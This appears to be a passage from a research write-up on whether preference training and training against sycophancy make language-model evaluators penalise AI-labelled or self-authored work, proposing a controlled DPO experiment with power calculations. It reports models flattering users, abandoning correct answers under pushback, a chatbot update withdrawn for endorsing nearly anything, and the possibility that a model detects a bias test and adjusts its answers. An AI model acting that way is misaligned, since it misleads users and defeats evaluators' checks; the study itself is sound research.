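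The result is a log-odds score, where 0 means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is not significantly different from neutral. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country or region. Six out of seven could be chance (p = 0.125), but a test that also accounts for the sizes of the shifts gives p = 0.032.

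A base model that appears neutral may still have a preference that the question doesn't reveal. The base version of Mistral 7B put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so its choice between them is weak evidence of what it prefers. Bladon and Bent also can't tell which part of post-training caused the shifts, because the developers didn't disclose enough about their methods.

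Other biases seem to survive preference training. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained models on several preference datasets and measured covert bias, which appears in a model's reactions to African American English. The bias differed between Llama 3 and Mistral from the start, and preference training left it largely unchanged in both. Preference training may alter reactions to a named group more easily than reactions to a way of writing. If the same held for AI authorship, training would change the label effect more than the origin effect, but two studies with different models and tasks can't establish that.

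Comparing a base model with a chat model can also mislead if the base model can't do the task in the format used. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested a different kind of cue. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in the hint. When both versions read the questions in chat format, post-training seemed to make four of six models more likely to switch. In plain text, which both versions can handle, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of the four. Most of the base models could barely answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. Similarly, a base model might show no penalty for AI labels just because it isn't doing the task.

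A change that appears after post-training may also have little to do with the content of the training data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant replies that contained no hints. In chat format, it followed hints about as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. The last stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, even though it rewarded checkable answers rather than human approval. An author label, like a hint, is a cue in the prompt, so a larger label effect after post-training would not by itself show that the raters caused it.

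Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026) comes closer to testing AI authorship. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. His measure, d′, is zero if a model can't tell them apart and negative if it rates human texts as more AI-like than AI ones. With the same plain prompt, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average, and several models ended with a negative d′. Where checkpoints were available, most of the drop occurred during instruction tuning. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2 7B's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage and was −0.46 after preference training.

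Laubrock asked models to judge who wrote a text, not how good it was. The results are still relevant to bias in evaluators, because a bias can spread between the word "AI" and unlabelled AI text only if the model connects the two. They suggest that post-trained models often make this connection badly. With short chat messages, most of them took long words and low readability as signs of AI, although in that collection these features were more typical of human writing.

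He then fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs added about 2,000 judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a German news article. In different runs, the labels for these judgements were correct, random or based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. Another run used the same articles with an unrelated yes-or-no question, to check whether practice at judging could by itself explain any effect.

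Training on correct labels made the model better at identifying AI text in newspapers and textbooks. On chat messages it became worse than chance, because some features it had learned to associate with AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. If preference training can teach a bias against AI style in the same way, an evaluator trained on news articles could give lower scores to chat messages written by people.

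## Whether training against sycophancy makes models disparage AI work

Training against sycophancy teaches a model to praise less and disagree more, so it could plausibly make an evaluator harsher on AI work. Nobody seems to have compared an evaluator's scores for AI-labelled work before and after such training. The closest experiments show that the training can make models reject users' correct suggestions, which is a different fault from disparaging AI work.

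### How preference data rewards sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. In some prompts the user claimed to have written the text or to like it, and in others the user denied writing it or disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether each comment was more positive than one made on the same text without such a remark. The chatbots often gave more positive feedback when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. For example, Claude 2 called an argument about the colour of the sun strong when the user liked it, but when the user disliked it, Claude 2 found a "flawed premise" and wrongly denied that sunlight contains all the visible colours.

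Language models had written the arguments and poems, so this test partly measured how models judge AI text when it is falsely attributed to the user. It also shows that sycophancy can make a model harsh, which must be possible if deference to users causes models to rate work lower when it is labeled as AI-written.

To see whether human feedback rewards this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. GPT-4 recorded which response in each pair had more of 23 features, such as truthfulness or agreement with the user. They then predicted people's choices with a formula close to Bradley–Terry:

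P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight people seem to give the feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

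Optimisation can turn a small preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes this to "reward tilt", a gap in reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. If agreeing raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, its reward is 0.24 higher. Under the relation between rewards and probabilities that DPO uses, full optimisation then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.24/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of 11, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 92% of the time.

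In practice, preference training seems to add much less. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the checkpoints of three open models. After instruction tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

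The preference data also looks less damaging in newer work. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used. The preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In two other collections the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gap in the first collection reached 15.1 points when users made valid claims about their own actions or work, where agreeing was appropriate. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn from such cases that agreeing with users earns a reward.

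User feedback can have a stronger effect. Lambert reports that OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks when it trained an update to GPT-4o. That reward outweighed the others, and OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025, three days after releasing it, because the model endorsed almost anything users told it.

### What developers penalise

Developers can penalise excessive praise, agreement with false claims, or changing an answer under pressure. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that agreement and praise are separate behaviours inside models, so training against one may not reduce the other.

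The simplest method penalises agreement by fine-tuning a model on invented conversations in which the user suggests a wrong answer and the reply rejects it. Developers can also change the reward. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, describe work that subtracts a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends rewarding justified disagreement and giving user satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with a needed correction. Sharma and colleagues left their reward model unchanged but placed a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Responses selected using these scores were less sycophantic.

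When an automated judge supplies the reward, developers can rewrite its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often.

Written principles can cover all three behaviours. An instruction in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) forbids unearned validation, softened corrections and changes of position under social pressure. Short instructions are less dependable. *SWAY* (2026) reports that adding "Do not be sycophantic" to a prompt left sycophancy largely unchanged but made it worse in some models.

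Researchers can also intervene in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and then asks the model to choose A or B. They found a direction associated with sycophancy by comparing the model's activations for answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't. Adding this direction to the activations made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model less so. The two answers to each question differed only in one letter, so the direction reflects agreement, and none of the examples used to find it contained praise. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) instead retrained a small set of neurons in two Gemma 2 models.

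Training a model to reject false claims teaches it nothing about the quality of AI writing, but a penalty on praise should lower the marks it gives. The drop would probably be largest for work that users present as their own, because they usually want that work praised. A well-designed penalty would lower only undeserved marks. The scale in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), for instance, penalises praise out of proportion to the work.

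Training a model to keep its answer when challenged rewards it for defending its own work. If that habit carried over to grading, it would strengthen self-attribution bias, the opposite of self-disparagement. To learn to be harsher towards AI authors in particular, a model would need training data in which the harsher comment is preferred more often for AI-labelled texts than for others, and none of these methods requires such data.

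### Severity and author bias

A drop in marks for AI work does not by itself show a bias against AI. In this invented example, an evaluator marks one story under four author labels. The last three columns show possible results of training against sycophancy.

| Stated author | Before training | Harsher on everything | Harsher on the user's work | Harsher on its own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 8.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
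| Another person | 7.7 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Another AI | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| The evaluator | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

If the evaluator becomes harsher on everything, every story loses a full point, including the AI's. The gap between another person's story and another AI's stays at 1.2, so the evaluator is more severe but its author bias is unchanged. If the evaluator becomes harsher only on the user's work, the user's story goes from 0.7 above another person's to 0.3 below it, which is a new bias against a human author. Only the last column shows new self-disparagement, because the evaluator's own story goes from 0.3 above another AI's to 0.7 below it.

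Training that makes an evaluator equally harsher on all work can still hurt AI work more than human work. Suppose a story needs a 6 to pass. Before training, it passes under all four labels, though it scores lower under the two AI labels. After training lowers every score by one point, it passes only under the two human labels. Training didn't widen the gap between the labels, but that gap now determines whether the story passes. In pairwise choice, the same drop would cancel out.

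### Overcorrection

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measured how often models trained against sycophancy reject correct suggestions. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, the researchers had the user suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions. Models trained instead with reinforcement learning on their reasoning accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

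The fault may be hard to avoid. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested several methods and found that they often reduced unjustified agreement but also reduced justified changes of position. The two behaviours relied on some of the same neurons and attention heads, which move information between words. Both results concern how a model responds to users' claims, so they don't show how suppressing sycophancy affects the marks it gives different authors.

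Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, did find a bias against users. They described a bet between the user and a friend on a factual question to four models and asked who had won. They used 100 questions, varied the roles and the order of the answers, and had each model judge every version 50 times. The figures are averages over the order of the answers.

| Model | Ruled for the user when the user was right | Ruled for the friend when the friend was right |
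|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 82.8% | 96.6% |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.0% | 81.8% |

When Ben Natan and Tsur asked models to judge a bet between the user and a friend, Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. Claude and Mistral were no longer biased against the user when there was no bet and the user just asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?". Ben Natan and Tsur suspect that raters who value fairness taught the models to protect the other person, but they didn't test this by varying the training. It is also unclear whether a model would protect a rival AI in the same way.

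Several other tests compare the user's work or conduct with someone else's. Syco-bench measures how much more a model favours an idea when it comes from the user. Across models, scores on this test correlate only weakly with the benchmark's three other measures of sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) has models judge the same post when it is presented as the user's own and as an unspecified person's. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that first-person claims cause more sycophancy than third-person ones, so "I wrote this" should raise a mark more than "a colleague wrote this". Any of these tests could easily add an AI author.

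*Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a code-review experiment on the forum LessWrong, does name AI authors. Three open models had to choose between accepting a code change and testing it further. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious when it saw an author's name from any of the 12 families tested. The name "an external assistant" had the largest effect, lowering the model's probability of accepting a change by 20 percentage points, and the names of OpenAI's own models had the smallest. Among the model families, Google's Gemma did worst, with 34 of 126 acceptances or potential acceptances changed to further tests. The differences between names are author bias, but the drop common to all of them may be severity, if an ordinary human name causes it too.

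### Giving in to a user's criticism

Chatbots often say their correct work is wrong when a user objects to it. When Sharma and colleagues replied to chatbots' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions and changed its answer on 86%. For GPT-4, the figures were 42% and 32%.

That does not seem to reflect a low opinion of their own work, because the chatbots remained confident in whatever they answered next. Claude 1.3's average stated confidence was 90.6% for its first answers and 85.3% for its second. A model with a standing low opinion of its own answers should have doubted both.

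Yao and colleagues also found that models give in without reassessing their answers. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by how far its log-probability exceeded that of the alternative, then had a user object. When the user gave no reason or alternative, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model dropped answers more often than its base version. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones.

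Some of Google's models go further and berate themselves. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) put models through conversations designed to provoke frustration and rated the emotion in their replies. Gemma 3 27B's replies showed strong negative emotion in more than 70% of the eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so the outbursts seem to be reactions to the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell into spirals of self-deprecation.

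*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) reports responses in which Gemini described itself as perfectionist and prone to repeated apology, and attributed both traits to its training with human feedback. These responses are poor evidence of the cause, because a model can generate such an account from human writing about AI and about childhood.

Self-criticism in conversation also doesn't necessarily affect how a model grades. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave story ideas higher marks when they were labelled as its own. The evidence on Gemma 3 27B is less clear. It rated essays as much more harmful when Khullar and colleagues presented them as its own, but a harmfulness rating doesn't measure quality. If a model had a lasting bias against its own work, the bias should appear even in a new conversation where no user has complained.

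Lambert lists self-doubt and excessive apology alongside sycophancy as forms of pandering in over-optimised chatbots. If these behaviours have the same cause, training against sycophancy should also make models less apologetic about their own work.

### Why the penalty on AI labels might shrink

If evaluators mark down AI-labelled work because they expect users to prefer human writing, training against sycophancy should reduce the penalty. In the invented example, the gap of 1.2 between scores for work attributed to another person and work attributed to another AI might fall to 0.4.

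However, deference to the user may not be the cause. Yao and colleagues found that even base models give more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source, and that post-trained models rank sources in the same order. An author label may work similarly, by suggesting how reliable the text is. Training a model to withstand a user's objections could leave that ranking unchanged. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers from people or other models, and found that answers from human experts influenced them more than answers from other language models did. The experts were not the users, so penalizing agreement with the user wouldn't necessarily weaken their influence.

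The label penalty could also shrink because the evaluator doubts the label, which is different from deferring less to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes an instruction to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. "An AI wrote this story" is usually a claim by the user too. An evaluator that doubted such claims would give less weight to both AI and human labels.

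Current models differ enough in sycophancy to allow a rough check on whether deference causes the label penalty. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim depends on the user's apparent view of it. Among leading models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If deference is the cause, Claude Fable 5 should show a smaller penalty than GLM-5.2, although the two models differ in many other ways. A low score in conversation may also be a poor predictor of how a model grades, because all 18 models went along with users' claims much more often when the prompt was an instruction, as most grading prompts are.

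## How to test whether preference training is the cause

A researcher could train copies of one model on preference data that differ in only one respect, then give every copy the same grading test. The hypothesis is that training on preference data that rank human text above AI text teaches a model to give lower grades to work labelled as AI-written, or as its own.

### The training arms

The copies should all start from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, so that earlier training can't explain any difference between them. OLMo 3 7B would be convenient, because *Olmo 3* (2025) provides the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of its training. The researcher takes prompts that people have already answered, such as story prompts, and has the starting checkpoint answer them too. The researcher then trains each copy with DPO.

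| Arm | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Human wins | Human text | AI text |
| AI wins | AI text | Human text |
| Coin flip | Either one, at random | The other |
| Human wins, labelled | Human text headed "Author: human" | AI text headed "Author: AI" |
| Anti-sycophancy | Reply that corrects the user's mistake | Reply that agrees with it |
| Anti-sycophancy coin flip | Either reply, at random | The other |

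The starting checkpoint writes all the AI text, so the human-wins arm trains a copy of it to reject its own earlier writing. Self-disparagement is most likely to appear under this setup. The coin-flip arm uses the same texts but picks the preferred one at random, so the model can't learn a general rule about authorship. Any change in that arm comes from the training procedure or from exposure to the texts.

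In the labelled arm, the author line must be part of the response, because DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. As a result, the copy will learn to write "Author: human" at the top of its answers. The grading test should use different wording, so that it measures more than a reaction to that exact phrase. The anti-sycophancy arm needs its own coin-flip arm, because it uses different conversations, none of which mention AI authorship.

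If the human texts were better or longer, the copies of the model could learn to prefer better or longer text. Readers who don't know which texts are AI-written should therefore score every text, and the researcher should keep only pairs with similar scores and lengths. Counting how often certain features appear in the chosen and rejected responses, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does, would show what else separates the human and AI texts. Matching can't remove every difference, because some differences are what make text sound AI-written.

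Human text will also be less predictable to the model than its own text, so the human-wins arm may change the model more than the AI-wins arm does. Researchers should compare both arms with the coin-flip arm as well as with each other.

The experiment should be repeated on a second base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, and found that the biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. The study used instruction tuning rather than preference training, but it makes pretraining a serious rival explanation.

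Training should also be long enough to overcome what the model inherited from its base model. Christian and colleagues found that more preference data reduced these inherited differences in reward models, but a large gap remained in some models after more than 630,000 comparisons. Testing each copy at several points during training would show whether an effect is still growing.

### The grading test

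The copies then grade new texts, again matched for quality. People wrote a third of them, an unrelated model wrote a third and the starting checkpoint wrote a third. The copies grade each text in separate conversations, with no label and with each of the labels "written by a person", "written by an AI", "written by another language model" and "written by you". Because every text gets every label, many of the labels are false.

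The label effect is the difference between the "AI" and "person" scores. The difference between the "you" and "another language model" scores shows whether ownership matters when both labels refer to an AI. The "person" label adds the comparison that Chae and colleagues' experiment lacked.

A sixth condition uses a placebo label, such as "file 7F2K". *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) compared evaluators' scores for 90 texts under different filenames. The evaluators favoured human authors over language models, but often gave the lowest scores when the filename was uninformative, which is another reason to keep the unlabelled condition. The effect of a label also varied with the context, often by more than its average size, so testing many texts is better than testing a few texts many times.

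The copies should give scores out of 10, answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this good enough to publish?" and choose between pairs shown in both orders. Some of the work should be code with tests, so that researchers can see whether an AI label makes a copy reject code that works. Khullar and colleagues chose programming problems that a weaker model had failed, so that plausible but faulty answers would be common.

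Self-attribution bias needs a separate condition, because it was strongest when the evaluator had written the work itself. Each copy writes new answers and rates them twice, once in the user's message and once in the assistant's previous turn. Because the copies will write different answers, the test compares each copy's two ratings of the same answer. Having each copy also rate another model's answers in the same two positions shows how much of the change comes from position alone.

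### The regression

Chae and colleagues' regression crossed the label with the true source. Their equation can be extended with terms for the training. For the human and AI labels, in the human-wins and coin-flip arms, it becomes:

score = β₀ + β_L × [AI label] + β_A × [AI-written] + β_T × [human-wins arm] + β_LT × [AI label and human-wins arm] + β_AT × [AI-written and human-wins arm] + copy + copy's label effect + text + error

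The brackets are 1 or 0, as in the earlier equations. The copy term allows some training runs to produce more lenient evaluators than others, and the next term allows the label effect to vary between runs of the same arm. Without that term, the regression would treat thousands of judgements by one copy as independent tests of the training. For yes-or-no answers, the same terms would predict the log-odds of a yes.

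Suppose copies in the coin-flip arm give human-written stories an average of 7.1 under the human label and 6.2 under the AI label, while copies in the human-wins arm give them 7.6 and 6.4. The label effect is then −0.9 in the coin-flip arm and −1.2 in the human-wins arm. The difference, −0.3, is β_LT, and it is the only part of the penalty caused by choosing human text in training, since the other 0.9 also appears in the coin-flip arm. The rise from 7.1 to 7.6 under the human label is β_T, a change in leniency. β_AT is the corresponding difference between arms for the origin effect.

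### What each route predicts

The table shows the predicted label effect in the base model and the predicted change in each arm compared with its coin-flip control. A minus sign means a larger penalty on AI-labelled work, and a plus sign means a smaller one. Signs in brackets apply only if the model extends what it learns about style to the word "AI".

| Route | Base model | Human wins | AI wins | Human wins, labelled | Anti-sycophancy |
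|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters know the author and dislike AI | 0 | 0 (−) | 0 (+) | − | 0 |
| Human text chosen, AI text rejected | 0 | 0 (−) | 0 (+) | − | 0 |
| Optimisation against a reward model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deference to human judgement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Criticism of AI in pretraining text | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two routes lead to identical predictions because the model gets the same training signal whether raters chose the human text or the developer decided to mark it as preferred. Only a developer's records could show which happened.

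None of the arms tests the reward-model route, because they all use DPO. To test it, a researcher would need to add an arm, training a reward model on ordinary pairs of AI responses and then optimising copies against it. If this route produces the bias, the copies should increasingly overrate unlabelled AI text as optimisation continues.

### How many judgements

Suppose the copies answer yes or no, and say yes about half the time. Comparing the label effects in two arms takes four groups of judgements, or cells, one for each label in each arm. With n independent judgements per cell, each cell's share of yes answers has a variance of 0.25/n, so the difference between the two label effects has a variance of 4 × 0.25/n, or 1/n. The sample-size formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing two models then becomes:

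n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 3,100 judgements per cell, and detecting one of ten points takes about 780.

Using the same texts in every arm can reduce these sample sizes, because differences between texts cancel out. Reading the probability a copy assigns to "yes" instead of sampling an answer can also reduce them. If the change in the label effect between arms had a standard deviation of 20 points across texts, 126 texts would be enough to detect a five-point average change.

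Asking about ten texts once each gives a more precise estimate than asking about one text ten times. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. Texts written from the same prompt aren't fully independent. On one reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for the similar dependence between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error.

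### How many training runs

Training is partly random, so training the same model again on the same data with a different random seed gives a different copy. Collecting more judgements from each copy measures that copy more precisely but doesn't measure how much another copy would differ.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and built five more training sets in response to differences in accuracy. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

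The standard deviation of those scores was 4.4 points. If label effects varied as much between runs, the standard error of the difference between two arms would be:

√( 2 × (0.044² + 0.5/n) / R )

R is the number of training runs per arm, and n is the number of judgements per cell in each run.

| Training runs per arm | Judgements per cell in each run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,140 | 6.5 points |
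| 1 | 100,000 | 6.2 points |
| 14 | 3,140 | 1.7 points |
| 17 | 800 | 1.7 points |

An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. With one run per arm, an analysis that ignored the variation between runs would give that figure, but the true standard error would be 6.5 points. Reducing it to 1.8 would take 14 to 17 runs per arm, because collecting more judgements does not reduce the variation between runs.

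The label effect may vary less between seeds than accuracy does, because a copy that is lenient towards everything has the same label effect as a strict one. Some behaviours hardly depend on the seed. For example, all three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's copies almost always reasoned in Greek. But Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did.

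Side effects of training can vary especially widely with the random seed. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training a model's response style increased its stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three different seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the harmfulness score of one small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

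A pilot with about five coin-flip runs would give a rough estimate of the variation between runs. Even if that variation were small, each arm would need at least four runs for an exact permutation test to give a p-value below 0.05. With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two equal groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four runs per arm, there are 70 ways, and the smallest is 0.03.

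### Cheaper tests

A researcher without the budget to train dozens of copies could have public checkpoints judge the same texts with the authorship labels swapped. *Coopshift* (2026) lists 21 checkpoints, with a base, an instruction-tuned and a further-trained version from each of seven model families. In four families the further-trained version is a DPO release, so comparing it with the instruction-tuned version isolates the effect of preference training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists similar sequences for OLMo 2 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Comparing these would show whether the effect depends on model size.

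The researcher has to check that each base model is the one the later versions were trained from. InternLM2, for example, has two public base models, and the instruction-tuned model was not trained from the one that had extra pretraining.

Base models follow instructions poorly, so the test should use the same plain-text prompt for every version and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, as Bladon and Bent did for countries. It should add up the probabilities of the different forms of each letter, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and exclude models that put little probability on either letter. One of Bladon and Bent's chat models, Yi, seemed to put little probability on either letter until they added the opening bracket that it would otherwise write first.

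The value of a human label over an AI label, g, is half the change in log-odds when the labels are swapped. Suppose g is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 after instruction tuning and 0.7 after DPO. Instruction tuning would then have added 0.4 and preference training 0.1. Laubrock also tested a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Results from that version could show whether a penalty for the AI label can appear without instruction tuning.

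Four DPO families can suggest a direction but not establish one, since even four shifts in the same direction would give a p-value of only 0.125. The developers also used different preference data. For OLMo 3, at least, anyone can search that data for human-written answers and for phrases like "As an AI language model".

The other inexpensive test uses existing judgements to check whether the AI-label penalty is larger for an evaluator's own text. The data are public and come from Haverals and Martin's second study, in which 14 models judged one another's style exercises. A researcher would calculate the label effect for each of the 196 pairs of evaluator and author, remove the averages for each evaluator and each author, and compare the 14 own-text pairs with the other 182. Żatuchin's permutation test would work here too, but with 14 models there are too many possible relabellings to try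 them all, so the researcher would use a random sample.

With about 30 verdicts per condition in each pair, the difference would have a standard error of roughly 3.6 points, so the data could reliably detect a gap of about 10 points but not one of 3. The true labels named the model that wrote each text, so a gap could be a response to the evaluator's own name or to its own style. All 14 models are post-trained, so the result could not show whether preference training is the cause, but a much larger penalty on their own text would be the clearest sign yet of self-disparagement.

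### How the test could mislead

If the quality matching fails, the human-wins arm may teach the copies to recognise better writing. Having the copies grade some pairs in which readers clearly prefer the AI text would reveal this. A copy would choose the AI text if it had learned to recognise quality, but not if it had learned to reject AI style.

A post-trained copy given a story labelled "written by an AI" may also detect that it is being tested for bias and correct for it, which a base model is much less likely to do. Training would then seem to have removed a penalty that remains in ordinary use. Some labels should therefore be less conspicuous, for example in a filename or in one field of a longer form. If the penalty is larger with those labels, the copy was probably correcting for the conspicuous ones. Moving the label out of the user's own words also helps with the anti-sycophancy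 arm, where training may have made copies discount whatever the user says.

Labels differ in prestige as well as in authorship. Marioriyad and colleagues found that swapping "expert" and "unknown" moved GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, while swapping "human" and "unknown" moved them by 7. If training made the copies favor high-status labels more, that could widen the gap between "person" and "AI". Testing a pair of labels that doesn't mention AI, such as "an experienced writer" and "a beginner", would show whether training had this effect.

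The hardest problem to spot is that training can make a model's choices less random, which would exaggerate the label effect, as it may have in Haverals and Martin's comparison of models with people. To check for this, researchers can include texts with a fixed amount of damage, such as one missing paragraph, and compare the label effect with the damage effect. Suppose training doubles both effects on the log-odds, from 0.3 to 0.6 for the label and from 1 to 2 for the damage. The label effect is still 30% as large as the damage effect, so the bias hasn't changed.

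Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, makes this worse. A label that lowers the probability of a yes from 52% to 48% would then change every yes to a no. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and recommends reading the probabilities where possible.

### Results that would refute the hypothesis

If the training worked, copies from the human-wins arm should score unlabeled AI text lower than copies from the AI-wins arm do. If they don't, the training didn't produce even a preference about style, and an unchanged label effect would be little evidence against preference training as the cause.

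If they do, but the label effects in the two arms stay within five points of each other, then rejecting AI text does not teach a penalty on AI labels, at least not one large enough to matter. This conclusion requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −5 and +5 points, so a non-significant result isn't enough. The design with 14 runs would meet this requirement if the estimate were close to zero, since the interval would extend about 3.4 points either side.

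The hypothesis also fails if the penalty grows equally in the human-wins, AI-wins and coin-flip arms. In that case, DPO itself would be changing how the model responds to labels, regardless of which text it rewards. If only the labelled arm differs, training can teach the penalty directly, but a learned preference against AI style doesn't by itself make the model penalize the word "AI".

The human-wins arm also tests for self-disparagement, because it rejects the model's own writing thousands of times. If this teaches the model to disparage its own work, the score for "written by you" should fall relative to the score for "written by another language model". If the gap stays the same or moves the other way, this kind of training doesn't produce self-disparagement even under favourable conditions. If the label effects in the anti-sycophancy arm and its control stay within five points of each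 other, training against sycophancy has little effect on the penalty in either direction.

For models already in use, the public checkpoints are more informative than the new arms. If base models that can do the task show the full penalty and DPO leaves it unchanged, preference training isn't needed to explain the penalty, whatever the results in the new arms. A positive result in those arms would show only that human-over-AI preference data can cause the bias. Ordinary preference data contains few such pairs, so a developer would still have to check whether its own models had trained on enough of them to cause it.
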